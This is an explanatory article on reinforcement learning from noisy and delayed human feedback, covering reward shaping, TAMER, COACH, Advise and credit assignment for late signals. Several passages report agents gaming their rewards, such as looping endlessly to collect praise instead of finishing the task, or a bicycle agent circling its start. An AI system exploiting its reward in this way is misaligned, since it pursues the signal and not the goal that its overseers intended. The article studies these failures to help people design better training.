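# Reinforcement learning from noisy and delayed human feedback: how errors and lateness shape rewards and costs

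## What changes when a person supplies the reward?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a number called the reward, and gradually shifts towards actions that bring more reward. In a video game, the score can serve as the reward. Many useful tasks have no score, so engineers often have a person watch the agent and supply the reward. People react late and make mistakes, and an algorithm designed to learn from scores will learn from a mistaken reward exactly as it learns from a correct one.

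Taylor (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning Requires Human-in-the-Loop Framing and Approaches*, argues that people are always involved in reinforcement learning, because somebody has to choose the reward function before learning starts. When a person supplies the reward, they also keep giving signals while the agent learns. Retzlaff, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, list judgements of the agent's behaviour, advice about actions, preferences and demonstrations among the things people contribute during learning.

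Language models are the best-known case. Raters choose between two answers, and developers use those choices to train a reward model, usually a neural network that predicts human judgements. The language model then learns to write answers that the reward model scores highly. ChatGPT learned this way, and researchers are still developing the approach. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026), for example, takes 200,000 training prompts from an internal repository routinely used for post-training, the stage that follows a model's basic training on text.

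In robotics, the person more often holds a controller and takes over when something goes wrong. *How to Learn from What a Human Would Avoid?* (2026) applies this to a robot hand with 16 degrees of freedom, where every exploratory mistake uses up robot time and the person's attention. Human labour is expensive, and much of the year's work tries to reduce it. In *UniIntervene*, Deng, Gao and colleagues (2026) built a model that detects unproductive exploration and steers the robot out of it. It cut human interventions by 57% compared with earlier methods and raised the average success rate by 8.6%. *Human-Guided Online Reward Adaptation* (2026) reports a 28.0% cut in human effort across six manipulation tasks on real robots.

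### A robot, a parcel and two buttons

Suppose a delivery robot carrying a parcel is at a junction in an office building. It can reach the right office in two moves through the lobby or in four through the service corridor. A supervisor watches on camera and has two buttons, "good" and "bad".

The standard model for such a problem is the Markov decision process. It consists of states $s$ (where the robot is, whether it still has the parcel), actions $a$ (the moves), probabilities $P(s'|s,a)$ for the next state, a reward function $r(s,a)$ and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, and on nothing earlier. A policy $\pi(a|s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state. Learning means finding a policy with a high return, which is the sum of all future rewards after multiplying the reward at step $t$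 by $\gamma^t$. The value of a state is the return that the policy can expect from there:

$$V^\pi(s)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t r(s_t,a_t)\,\Big|\,s_0=s\Big]$$

The action value $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected return when the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ and follows the policy afterwards. Subtracting the state value $V^\pi(s)$ gives the advantage, $A^\pi(s,a)=Q^\pi(s,a)-V^\pi(s)$, which measures how much better the action is than the policy's usual behaviour in that state.

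Suppose delivery earns 1, everything else earns 0, and $\gamma=0.9$. Counting the first move as step 0, the lobby route earns its reward at step 1 and is worth 0.9, while the corridor route earns it at step 3 and is worth $0.9^3=0.729$. If the robot chooses between them with equal probability, the junction has a value of 0.8145, so turning into the lobby has an advantage of +0.0855 and turning into the corridor −0.0855. With $\gamma=1$, both routes are worth 1 and the robot has no incentive to take the shorter one. Both are worth 0 at the junction if $\gamma=0$, because neither earns a reward on the next move. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, shows the same effect of discounting in a five-state grid.

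If the buttons replace the reward for delivery, with +1 for "good" and −1 for "bad", the formulas can still be computed, but they assume that $r(s,a)$ is a fixed function whose output arrives with the action. A supervisor's presses come a moment later, and some are mistakes. They may also be policy-dependent, meaning that a supervisor who has watched the robot blunder all morning presses "good" for a turn that gets no press from one who expects better. It is also unclear which quantity a press reports. In the example above, the turn into the lobby has a reward of 0, an action value of 0.9 and an advantage of 0.0855, and a person who presses "good" could have any of these in mind.

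### Keeping some signals out of the reward

A "bad" might mean that the robot was slow, or that it nearly ran somebody over. Mixing the two in one number lets the agent buy a little danger with a little speed. The usual alternative is the constrained Markov decision process, which adds a cost function $c(s,a)$ and a limit $d$. Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, state the problem in this form:

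$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t r(s_t,a_t)\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t c(s_t,a_t)\Big]\le d$$

The goal is to earn as much reward as possible while keeping the average cost within the limit. Suppose half of all trips through the lobby force somebody to jump aside on the first move, at a cost of 1, and the building's manager will tolerate that on one trip in ten. Always taking the lobby breaks the limit, and always taking the corridor is slower than necessary. The best policy takes the lobby on one trip in five, chosen at random, for a value of about 0.763. Kushwaha and colleagues report that the optimal policy in such problems may have to mix actions to meet a limit exactly. Because the limit applies only on average, an individual trip can still go badly. A rule that must hold at every step needs something stricter, such as a filter that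 blocks any action that would break the rule.

### What the person can send, and where it goes

The two buttons produce ratings, each a number for one piece of behaviour. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (Metz, Geiszl and colleagues, 2025) uses a scale of 1 to 10. A comparison records which of two pieces of behaviour the person prefers, or a tie. Comparisons are popular because researchers assume that people find relative judgements easier than absolute scores. In an intervention, the supervisor takes the controls, which shows when they decided to step in and what they would rather have done.

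It also matters whether anyone asked for the feedback. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024) separates answers to a query from feedback that people volunteer. When feedback is voluntary, silence can count as agreement, but it can also mean that the supervisor was looking at something else.

A rating can serve directly as the reward, or it can supplement the task's own reward as a shaping reward, which is meant to speed up learning. Shaping is risky because the added reward can change which policy is best. In Murphy's example, a football-playing agent that earns a bonus for touching the ball might learn to touch it repeatedly instead of trying to win. A preference between two clips does not assign a number to any single action, so comparisons are normally used to train a reward model first.

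Interventions are the most flexible of these signals. *Res-HIL* (2026) uses the timing of a takeover to adjust the reward and trains the policy directly to copy the person's movements. *OHP-RL* (2026) leaves out the copying and uses interventions as reference signals that shape the policy updates. A designer could also assign each takeover a cost of 1 and cap how often takeovers happen. If the supervisor takes over too early, a policy that copies the supervisor learns some unneeded movements, whereas a policy under a cap on takeovers learns to avoid a place that was safe.

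### Three things called delay

Sometimes an action's consequence arrives long after the action. The result of the robot's choice at the junction is known only at the office door, however quick the supervisor is. Liotet (2023), in *Delays in Reinforcement Learning*, gives the example of chess, where rewarding the result is much simpler than designing a reward for every move. Late rewards may be less of an obstacle to reinforcement learning than their reputation suggests. *Spatial But Not Temporal Reward Sparsity Drives Slow Policy Learning* (2026) separates tasks that give a reward only at the end from tasks in which few actions earn any reward, and finds that the rarity of good actions is the main bottleneck. Giving the reward only at the end has a milder effect, because agents learn to reach the target first and improve their route afterwards.

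With feedback delay, only the label is late. For example, the robot clips a plant, and the supervisor presses "bad" a second later, when the robot is already driving well. Liotet calls this a reward collection delay and notes that it usually slows learning without harming the final policy. This applies only if the agent knows which action each label belongs to. *Choice-Model-Assisted Q-learning for Delayed-Feedback Revenue Management* (2026) describes a booking system in which cancellations and changes come to light 1 to 14 steps after the sale, so the cash received on a given day reflects both new orders and the outcomes of old ones. Each cancellation there belongs to an identifiable order, but a button press doesn't indicate which earlier behaviour it concerns. The agent has to work this out, a problem known as credit assignment.

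The delay in the environment and the delay in checking a result can vary independently. According to *The FIL Hypothesis* (2026), a task can have instant consequences but slow verification, or the reverse.

Lateness, finally, means missing a deadline, which is harmful in itself. *Latency-aware Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning for Semantic Communications* (Li, Lin and Aijaz, 2026) simulates a wireless network that updates the software on users' devices in response to people's ratings of quality. Each user has a deadline of between 6 and 12 milliseconds. A full retraining takes 8.4 milliseconds end to end, which meets some users' deadlines but misses the strictest by 2.4 milliseconds. The overshoot counts as a cost, and a scaled version of it also lowers the reward. The total time includes collecting feedback, so slow feedback can make the agent late, but the agent can also be late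 when feedback is prompt.

### Random slips and steady bias

Noise here means any difference between the feedback a person gives and the feedback they would give after careful thought. Some of this noise is random. The simplest model of random noise is a flip rate $\varepsilon$, the probability that a binary label is flipped. With $\varepsilon=0.1$, taking the majority of three independent labels for the same behaviour reduces the error rate from 10% to 2.8%.

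Collecting more labels does not correct a systematic error. *B-Pref* (2021), a set of tests for learning from preferences, includes randomly flipped labels and a short-sighted teacher who gives more weight to the end of a clip than to its beginning. Suppose one clip of three moves has true rewards of 1, 1 and 0, and another has 0, 0 and 1. The first is better, with a total of 2 against 1. A teacher who halves the weight with each step back from the end scores them 0.75 and 1 and prefers the worse clip every time, so more labels from that teacher would only make the agent more certain of the wrong answer.

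Human corrections seem to be both noisy and skewed. In *Q-OIL* (2026), eight people with experience of remote control supervised simulated robots on three tasks. The person's action beat the robot's in 51.8% to 69.9% of corrections, judged by a reference estimate of the best achievable return. The low end is barely better than chance, even though the supervisors were experienced. They also tended to step in when the robot's progress had stalled, so their interventions are a skewed sample of its behaviour.

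### Why so many of the people are programs

In much of this research, the feedback comes from a simulated oracle, a program that imitates the person, partly because the experiments need so much of it. *CueLearner* (2025) calls human annotators impractical for the number of experiments and repeated runs it needed, and uses human feedback only for a final navigation test. For their 2025 experiments, Metz and colleagues built datasets of 10,000 behaviour segments each, and made five of them to control for chance. At five seconds a judgement, one person would need about 14 hours to judge a single dataset.

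The better reason to use an oracle is that researchers can control its errors. An oracle usually computes its answers from a true reward that the learner never sees, so researchers know which labels are wrong and can set the error rate. The best-known early example, from Christiano and colleagues in 2017, compared the summed true rewards of two clips and then switched the answer 10% of the time. Oracles for language models are more elaborate. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* scores two responses with a reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human feedback, converts the scores into a probability, and uses it to draw a choice at random. The simulated rater is deliberately much larger than the 9-billion-parameter models being trained, because real raters' choices may also be more complex than the learner can represent.

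Results from scripted feedback have so far carried over unevenly to feedback from people. *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained the same method on scripted and on human preferences. The average scores over seven datasets were close, at 78.6 with scripted preferences and 75.5 with human ones. But with human preferences, the score was lower on one simulated walking task (90.8, compared with 108.1) and slightly higher on a hopping task.

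An oracle can also leave out realistic human delay. In the network that Li and colleagues simulate, a full retraining takes 8.4 milliseconds. Processing takes 5.0 of these, which leaves 3.4 for the human response, transmission and installation. Liotet cites studies that found an average human reaction time of 250 milliseconds in some populations. The simulation is a fair test of whether an algorithm can meet tight deadlines, but no live supervisor could give feedback that quickly.

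## Is human feedback a reward, a verdict on an action, or evidence about the best policy?

A designer can use the supervisor's "good" in three ways. It can count as reward, which the robot tries to maximize just as it does deliveries. It can train a model that predicts which actions the supervisor approves of. Or it can count as evidence, possibly wrong, about which action is best. The choice matters even if the supervisor never makes a mistake, because a robot that maximizes its total praise can learn the wrong route when the praise for each move is correct.

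### Praise added to the task reward

Suppose the supervisor presses "good" for every sensible move on either route, and each press adds 0.2 to the reward. With $\gamma=0.9$, the value of the lobby route rises from 0.9 to 1.28. The corridor route has four moves to praise instead of two, so its value rises from 0.729 to 1.417 and it becomes the better choice.

In 1998, Randløv and Alstrøm trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle. They rewarded it for driving towards a goal but did not punish it for driving away, and it learned to ride in circles around the starting point. Klassen's lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016), reduce the problem to a row of states where each move gives a reward of −1 and reaching the goal gives 100. If every forward move gives an extra 3, a step forward gives 2 and a step back gives −1, so the pair gives 1. Without discounting,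 an agent earns more by repeating that pair forever than by reaching the goal.

In 1999 Ng, Harada and Russell worked out a kind of bonus that avoids this. Give each state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, and pay the agent for the change in potential when it moves from $s$ to $s'$:

$$F(s,a,s')=\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

Along any path that ends after $T$ moves, the intermediate terms cancel:

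$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\big[\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\big]=\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0)$$

If the potential is zero where the task ends, only $-\Phi(s_0)$ is left, which is the same for every path from the starting state. The new action values are therefore $Q'(s,a)=Q(s,a)-\Phi(s)$. Subtracting the same number from the value of every action in a state doesn't change their order, so the best policy remains the best. Klassen points out that the identity holds for any policy, so near-optimal policies stay near-optimal too. On the row of states, potentials that rise by 3 per state add 3 to the reward for a forward step and subtract 3 for a backward one. *Calculus on MDPs* (Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave, 2022) relates this to conservative fields in physics, such as gravity, where a round trip yields no net energy.

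Button presses rarely fit this pattern. The supervisor would have to criticise each retreat exactly as strongly as they had praised the advance, and never miss one. Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues note in *Policy Shaping* that infrequent or inconsistent feedback breaks the condition. Changing standards also cause trouble. Bahrpeyma (2026) explains in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* that the classical guarantee requires a potential that stays fixed over time, but feedback shifts during training.

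The guarantee covers every possible environment, so a bonus that lacks it can still work well in a particular one. In *FRESH* (Xiao, Clark and colleagues, 2020), an operator reviewed recorded play from two Atari games and marked actions and states as good or bad, or chose "cannot tell". A group of neural networks learned to predict these labels. The agent earned a bonus of 1 when the networks agreed closely enough and it chose the action they predicted to be best, and 0 otherwise. This bonus isn't a difference of potentials, but the agent still scored 21.4% more than a human expert in Bowling and matched one in Skiing.

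### Positive circuits

Often there is no task reward, and the agent must learn from the trainer's presses alone. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, Knox and Stone studied what happens when an agent maximises the sum of these presses. They first noted that, of 46 people who had trained agents to play Tetris or drive a simulated car up a hill, 45 gave more praise than punishment, and the other gave equal amounts. Even the eight Tetris trainers whose agents could not clear ten lines a game praised more than they punished.

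This habit is dangerous in a task that ends at a goal, because if a loop of behaviour earns more praise than punishment on each lap, an agent with $\gamma=1$ can collect an unlimited total by never finishing. Knox and Stone call this the positive circuits problem. Only heavy discounting limits it. For example, a robot might step towards the lobby, earn 0.2 in praise, step back and repeat. With $\gamma=0.9$, this pacing is worth about 1.05, less than either praised route. With $\gamma=0.99$, it is worth about 10, while the better route is worth less than 2.

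Knox and Stone tested this directly on the hill-climbing task. They took 19 models of human reward, each learned from a different trainer, and ran a standard reinforcement learning algorithm on them at various discount factors, cutting off each attempt after 400 steps. With $\gamma=1$, all 19 models led to the worst possible score, and with $\gamma=0.99$, 18 of them did. Several agents performed well at first and then got worse as they found the loops. Yet for every model, the agent collected more predicted human reward per attempt at $\gamma=1$ than at $\gamma=0$.

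Those 19 people had trained agents that acted only on immediate reward, and they might have trained differently if the agents had also valued future reward. Knox and Stone therefore ran a second experiment in which 42 people trained an agent live in a 30-state grid, each with one of five discount factors. Success fell as the discount factor rose. One person who trained at $\gamma=0.9$ noticed that the robot hardly responded to the reward key and that only punishment worked. Trainers gave more punishment at high discount factors, but 35 of the 42 learned reward models still contained at least one loop with a positive total reward.

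Changing the task can reduce this bias, though collecting more labels would not. Knox and Stone (2014), in *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, made simple tasks continuing, so that an agent that reaches the goal returns to the start and can keep earning praise. This reduced the problem and in some cases removed it, and agents learned successfully while valuing future praise. The problem returned when the algorithm updated states near the agent more often than distant ones, as learners in large environments usually have to.

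### Predicting the trainer's approval

An agent that ignores future praise cannot be tempted by a growing total. This is how TAMER works, the method that Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, introduced. The name stands for "Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement". TAMER fits a function $\hat H(s,a)$ to the trainer's signals and then chooses the action with the highest prediction. In the simplest version, $\hat H$ is a weighted sum of features $f(s,a)$, such as the heights of the columns in Tetris. When a signal $h$ arrives, the weights move by

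$$\Delta w=\alpha\,\big(h-\hat H(s,a)\big)\,f(s,a)$$

where $\alpha$ is the size of the learning step. The method makes no update when the trainer is silent. When actions come too fast for people to label one by one, TAMER spreads each signal over several recent ones.

TAMER looks only one step ahead because the trainer is supposed to have looked further already. A supervisor who praises the turn into the lobby does so because they know where the lobby leads. The shaping theorem shows when this works exactly. If the potential $\Phi(s)$ equals the value of $s$ under the best policy, written $V^*(s)$, the expected reward plus bonus for a single action is

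$$r(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V^*(s')]-V^*(s)=Q^*(s,a)-V^*(s)$$

which is the action's advantage under the best policy. At the junction that is 0 for the lobby and −0.171 for the corridor, so comparing immediate numbers is enough to pick the right turn. This ideal signal is never positive. People mostly praise, but the difference does no harm to a learner that only compares the actions available in one state.

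In Tetris, TAMER agents trained by nine people cleared an average of 65.89 lines per game by the third game. Another method that learned a value function reached 50 lines after 120 games. But TAMER's best performance was far below that of algorithms that searched directly for good policies, which eventually cleared hundreds of thousands of lines, after 3,000 games or more. On the hill-climbing task, TAMER beat a well-tuned conventional learner for the first five attempts, and the two were comparable afterwards. Four of the 19 trainers on this task had no computer science background, and they did as well as the rest or marginally better.

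The low limit on performance comes partly from the design. Knox and Stone explain in their work on discounting that a learner that considers only immediate feedback can learn which actions the trainer wants, but not the goal behind them. If builders close the lobby, nothing a robot has learned this way would lead it to try the corridor, and it cannot discover a shortcut that the supervisor doesn't know. An agent that also counts future reward could find both routes, if its reward described the goal.

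### When the same step earns praise and then criticism

TAMER's model assumes that an action deserves roughly the same signal whenever it occurs. Knox and Stone suspected in 2009 that trainers expect more as the agent improves. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017) tested whether feedback depends on the learner's earlier behaviour. Online participants trained a virtual dog to reach a yellow square quickly without crossing green ones. They learned in advance that their dog was "bad", "alright" or "good" at the task. A bad dog walked straight through the green squares, an alright dog took a detour around them, and a good dog took the shortest permitted path.

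The dog followed a script regardless of the feedback. It behaved according to its label for two rounds, and in the third round every dog took the alright path. The researchers compared the feedback, given on a slider from −50 to 50, on the first step of that round, which was identical for everyone.

| Dog's behaviour in the first two rounds | Mean feedback on the same step | Median |
|---|---|---|
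| Bad | +9.8 | +24 |
| Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Good | −10.8 | −18 |

Earlier researchers had noticed that trainers give less feedback as training goes on, perhaps only because they get tired. Tiredness cannot explain this result, because all the participants were at the same point in the session.

MacGlashan and colleagues propose the advantage as a model of such feedback. If the delivery robot has a third option, a six-move detour worth $0.9^5\approx0.59$, and nearly always takes it, turning into the corridor has an advantage of about $0.729-0.59=+0.139$. Once the robot nearly always takes the lobby, the same turn has an advantage of about −0.171. A supervisor who reports the advantage will praise the corridor turn early in training and criticise it later, and their praise for the lobby turn will fade as the robot comes to make it every time.

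The dog experiment only partly supports the idea that human feedback equals the advantage. If a dog always takes the alright path, the advantage of the alright step is zero, but people's feedback for it averaged −18.3. That was lower than the mean for a dog that had got worse, although the difference was not statistically significant. Perhaps these trainers were comparing the step with the shortest path as well as with the dog's habits. The data clearly show that feedback depends on the learner's behaviour, but they are weaker evidence that it equals the advantage.

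If it does equal the advantage, a very simple learning rule follows. Let $\theta$ stand for the adjustable numbers in the policy, and let $\rho$ be the expected return. A standard result called the policy gradient theorem gives the direction in which $\rho$ rises fastest:

$$\nabla_\theta\rho=\sum_s d^\pi(s)\sum_a\nabla_\theta\pi_\theta(a|s)\,Q^\pi(s,a)$$

Here $d^\pi(s)$ measures how often the policy visits state $s$, with later visits discounted. The probabilities of all the actions in a state add up to 1, so their gradients add up to zero. Subtracting $V^\pi(s)$ from every action value therefore changes nothing, and $A^\pi(s,a)$ can replace $Q^\pi(s,a)$. The agent cannot sum over all states and actions, but it can use the ones it meets. Dividing by the probability of the chosen action corrects for how often the agent chooses it. With the person's feedback $f_t$ in place of the advantage,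 the update is

$$\Delta\theta_t=\alpha\,f_t\,\frac{\nabla_\theta\pi_\theta(a_t|s_t)}{\pi_\theta(a_t|s_t)}$$

MacGlashan and colleagues call the algorithm COACH, for "Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans". In ordinary actor-critic learning, a program called the critic estimates how much better or worse things went than expected. In COACH, a person provides that estimate. Silence counts as zero feedback and changes nothing. The real-time version applies each signal to the action taken a fixed number of steps earlier and gives some weight to the actions before it.

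COACH and TAMER respond differently to weak praise. MacGlashan and colleagues used TAMER to train a small wheeled robot to stay still near a ball, with many rapid rewards, and to drive forward when it saw only a cylinder. With both objects in view, the robot correctly stayed, but after a single reward for staying, it drove off. TAMER had lowered its estimate of the value of staying to reflect the small reward, and that estimate fell below the one for driving forward. In COACH, any positive signal makes the praised action more likely. The robot learned all five test behaviours with COACH in under two minutes each, whereas TAMER failed on the two that required combining behaviours. The trainer was one of the researchers, so this is better evidence that COACH can work than that ordinary users would succeed with it.

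A designer cannot count on every trainer to report advantages. In *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*, Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021) examined three kinds of trainer. One reports the one-step reward, another reports 1 or 0 for whether the action agrees with a target policy, and the third reports the advantage. TAMER fails with one-step rewards because both turns at the junction earn 0. The original COACH omits the discount factor and so acts as if $\gamma=1$, which can lead it to a distant reward when a nearer one is worth more after discounting. Their variant, E-COACH, multiplies the feedback at step $t$ by $\gamma^t$ and credits it to all the earlier actions in the same attempt. Assuming feedback without errors, they proved that E-COACH converges with all three kinds of trainer, though possibly only to a local optimum.

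Their proof for the 1-or-0 trainer also assumes that the trainer keeps giving 1s forever. If delivery ends the attempt, the lobby route earns 1 + 0.9 = 1.9. A robot that keeps stepping forward and back earns 1 for each forward step, a discounted total of about 5.26. Positive circuits can therefore reappear in tasks that end at a goal, even when every label is correct.

### Labels as evidence

Griffith and colleagues' algorithm, Advise, never converts a label into a reward. It treats "right" and "wrong" as noisy reports about whether an action is optimal. Let $C$ be the consistency, the assumed probability that a label is correct, so that $C=1-\varepsilon$ in terms of the flip rate. Suppose an action has received $n_+$ "right" labels and $n_-$ "wrong" ones. If the action is optimal, the probability of those labels is proportional to $C^{n_+}(1-C)^{n_-}$. If it isn't, the two exponents change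 places. Starting from even odds, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(\text{optimal})=\frac{C^{\Delta}}{C^{\Delta}+(1-C)^{\Delta}},\qquad \Delta=n_+-n_-$$

Two "right" labels and no "wrong" ones give $\Delta=2$. With $C=0.8$, the probability that the action is optimal is $0.64/(0.64+0.04)$, or about 0.94. With $C=0.55$, it is $0.3025/(0.3025+0.2025)$, or about 0.60. At $C=0.5$ the labels are random, and the probability is always one half. To be 94% sure with labels that are right 55% of the time, the agent needs a lead of 14 "right" labels, which takes about 140 labels on average for an optimal action. When $C=0.8$, it needs a lead of only two, which takes three or four labels on average.

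When only one action in each state is optimal, the probability of an action also depends on the labels given to the other actions. The probability of action $a$ is then proportional to $C^{\Delta_a}(1-C)^{\sum_{j\ne a}\Delta_j}$. Advise multiplies this feedback policy by the policy the agent has learned from the task's reward, then rescales the result to sum to 1. Suppose the robot estimates from its own experience that the lobby has a 30% chance of being the better turn, and the supervisor has pressed "good" for it twice. With $C=0.8$ the combined probability is 87%, and with $C=0.55$ it is 39%. *Active Query Selection for Crowd-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) builds on the same product for feedback from crowds.

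The presses are not part of the reward, so the agent cannot earn anything by collecting them. If errors are independent and $C$ is above one half, the agent will eventually identify the best action given enough labels. However, the formula does not correct for changing standards. If a supervisor praises the corridor turn ten times while the robot is still bad at its job, they have to criticise it ten times just to bring the estimate back to even. Advise therefore suits a trainer who has fixed standards but sometimes presses the wrong button. COACH keeps no tally of past praise and criticism, so it suits a trainer whose standards rise.

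### Comparing the methods when labels are wrong

Griffith and colleagues tested Advise on small versions of Pac-Man and Frogger, using feedback from a simulated oracle that knew an optimal action for every state. They compared it with three methods that turn labels into numbers. Reward shaping adds the number to the task reward. Action biasing adds it to the action values, but only when the learner is choosing an action. Control sharing sometimes selects the action from the feedback alone. In the results below, the first number in each pair is for Pac-Man and the second is for Frogger. Zero means the learner performed the same as it did without feedback, and a negative number means it performed worse.

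| Method | Every action labelled, all labels right | Half labelled, 80% right | Every action labelled, 55% right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advise | 0.77 / 0.45 | 0.13 / 0.22 | −0.01 / 0.02 |
| Action biasing | 0.58 / 0.16 | 0.25 / 0.09 | −0.33 / 0.05 |
| Reward shaping | 0.54 / 0.11 | 0.17 / 0.05 | −0.47 / 0.00 |
| Control sharing | 0.34 / 0.07 | −0.18 / 0.01 | −2.87 / −0.32 |

Labels that were barely better than chance helped Advise little but did it almost no harm. The comparison with the other methods somewhat favours Advise, because it received the true value of $C$ while they kept settings that the researchers had tuned for perfect feedback. When the true consistency was 0.8, assuming 0.55 made Advise nearly ignore the labels. Assuming 1.0 made it learn faster in these two games, though Griffith and colleagues warn that too much trust in the labels can lead to a worse policy, especially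 when feedback is rare.

Choosing a reward size for each label implicitly assumes how consistent the feedback is. In Pac-Man, action biasing with a reward of 1,000 per label beat the no-feedback baseline when 80% of labels were right, but fell far below it when 55% were. At 55%, the best reward was zero. Advise adjusts for consistency $C$ by shifting the log-odds by $\ln\frac{C}{1-C}$ for each label, which is 1.39 at $C=0.8$ and 0.20 at $C=0.55$. With reward shaping in Frogger, any reward above 1 could send the agent into endless loops when feedback was infrequent or inconsistent.

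Yu, Yang and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Shaping Strategies in Human-in-the-loop Interactive Reinforcement Learning*, found that the ranking of methods can reverse. They left out Advise and added Q augmentation, which adds the human signal to the learned action values. In their second task, balancing a pole on a moving cart, all four methods did worse than learning alone when the labels were random and each was worth 10, and control sharing never settled on a policy. Raising the share of correct labels from 50% to 51% was enough to put reward shaping slightly ahead of learning alone. In general, errors hurt action biasing and control sharing more, because a wrong label directly affects the next choice. But when each label was worth 100, even a few errors badly hurt reward shaping and Q augmentation. This is a good reason to keep label values small when the error rate is unknown.

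The oracles in both studies judged an action the same way regardless of the agent's earlier behaviour, so neither comparison shows how much rising standards would harm each method's performance. Yu and colleagues also had ten volunteers give feedback, and in Pac-Man the agents learned better from the volunteers than from the oracle. The oracle judged moves against one winning strategy and marked all others as wrong, including moves that belonged to other winning strategies. The volunteers sometimes approved of moving towards the ghost to reach food sooner, but the oracle rarely did. That approval would have counted as noise if it had been scored against the oracle's policy.

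## Which action does a late signal refer to?

People usually take 0.2 to 0.8 seconds to give feedback on an event, according to MacGlashan and colleagues. The wheeled robot they trained chose an action every 33 milliseconds, so it made 6 to 24 more decisions before a signal arrived. A learner that applies each signal to the latest action will therefore almost always reward or blame the wrong action.

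Slow tasks avoid the problem because trainers have time to judge each action before the next. Knox and Stone's Tetris agents, for example, placed less than one piece a second. Their simulated car acted about every 150 milliseconds, too fast for trainers to do this. Even so, an attentive trainer is responding to something from the last few seconds, so the signal can refer to only a limited number of actions.

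The delay also depends on what the person has to judge. Knox and Stone relied on a 1984 study by William Hockley, in which people took longer to respond as a visual search became more complex. Electrodes on the scalp can detect a reaction sooner than a button can. *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback* (Poole and Lee, 2021) describes a brain signal that follows a perceived error, with a negative peak after 80 to 300 milliseconds and a positive one after 200 to 500. So at least part of the delay in a button press seems to come after the brain registers the mistake.

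### Spreading the signal over recent steps

TAMER, which learns to predict the trainer's approval, treats the delay as a random quantity with a probability density $p(x)$. It assumes that each signal refers to one step, without knowing which. If a step began $b$ seconds before the signal and ended $e$ seconds before it, its credit is the probability that the delay falls between those times:

$$c=\int_e^b p(x)\,dx$$

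The credits of all the steps add up to 1. TAMER multiplies each step's predicted approval by its credit and compares the total with the signal $h$. The error then changes the weights, and steps with more credit have more influence on the change:

$$\Delta w=\alpha\Big(h-\sum_i c_i\hat H(s_i,a_i)\Big)\sum_i c_i f(s_i,a_i)$$

Knox and Stone give the example of a gamma distribution of delays with shape 2.0 and scale 0.28 seconds, which peaks at 0.28 seconds and then tails off. The probability of a delay shorter than $x$ seconds is $1-e^{-x/0.28}(1+x/0.28)$, which is 0.53 at half a second, 0.87 at one second and 0.97 at a second and a half. If a robot acts every half second and the signal arrives just as a step ends, that step gets a credit of 0.53, the step before it gets 0.34, and the one before that gets 0.10. The table below compares these credits with those from a uniform density from 0.2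 to 4 seconds.

| Time before the signal | Credit with the gamma density | Credit with the uniform density |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.5 s | 0.53 | 0.08 |
| 0.5 to 1 s | 0.34 | 0.13 |
| 1 to 1.5 s | 0.10 | 0.13 |
| 1.5 to 2 s | 0.02 | 0.13 |
| 2 to 4 s (four steps together) | 0.01 | 0.53 |

Under the uniform density, each step wholly inside the window gets 0.5/3.8, or about 0.13, of the credit. The latest step gets less because its last 0.2 seconds are too recent. Knox and Stone always ruled out delays under 0.2 seconds, but the plain gamma density allows them. Cutting off the gamma density at 0.2 seconds and rescaling the rest changes the first three credits to 0.44, 0.40 and 0.12. For the simulated car, Knox and Stone used a uniform density from 0.2 to 0.6 seconds, so a step wholly inside the window got 0.375 of the credit.

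### Deep TAMER and the falling pins

Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues (2017), in *Deep TAMER*, replaced TAMER's weighted sum of features with a neural network that learns from images of a game screen. They kept the integral but used it as a weight $w$ on the squared error of each step separately:

$$\ell=w\,\big[\hat H(s,a)-h\big]^2$$

This changes what the learner does with an ambiguous signal. In TAMER, a very low prediction for one recent step can account for a "bad" without any help from the others. Deep TAMER pulls the prediction for every step in the window towards the full signal. If the network could store a separate number for each state and action, that number would settle at a weighted average of the signals that followed:

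$$\hat H(s,a)=\frac{\sum_j w_j h_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

Warnell and colleagues thought separate errors better matched the idea that a signal refers to an individual step, but they did not test this change on its own. They also stored each signal with the steps in its window and trained on it repeatedly, because a 15-minute session produced only about 1,000 signals.

The test was Atari Bowling, with the uniform density from 0.2 to 4 seconds. Nine people each practised giving feedback for 10 minutes and then trained an agent for 15. On average, the agents overtook their trainers after 7 minutes and had passed a professional game tester by the end. Six of the nine agents scored higher than their trainers, although each trainer's own score came from only two games. The original TAMER learned no useful policy from the same screens in the same time. Two standard deep reinforcement learning algorithms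 also failed, and earlier research found that they did no better after tens of millions of steps.

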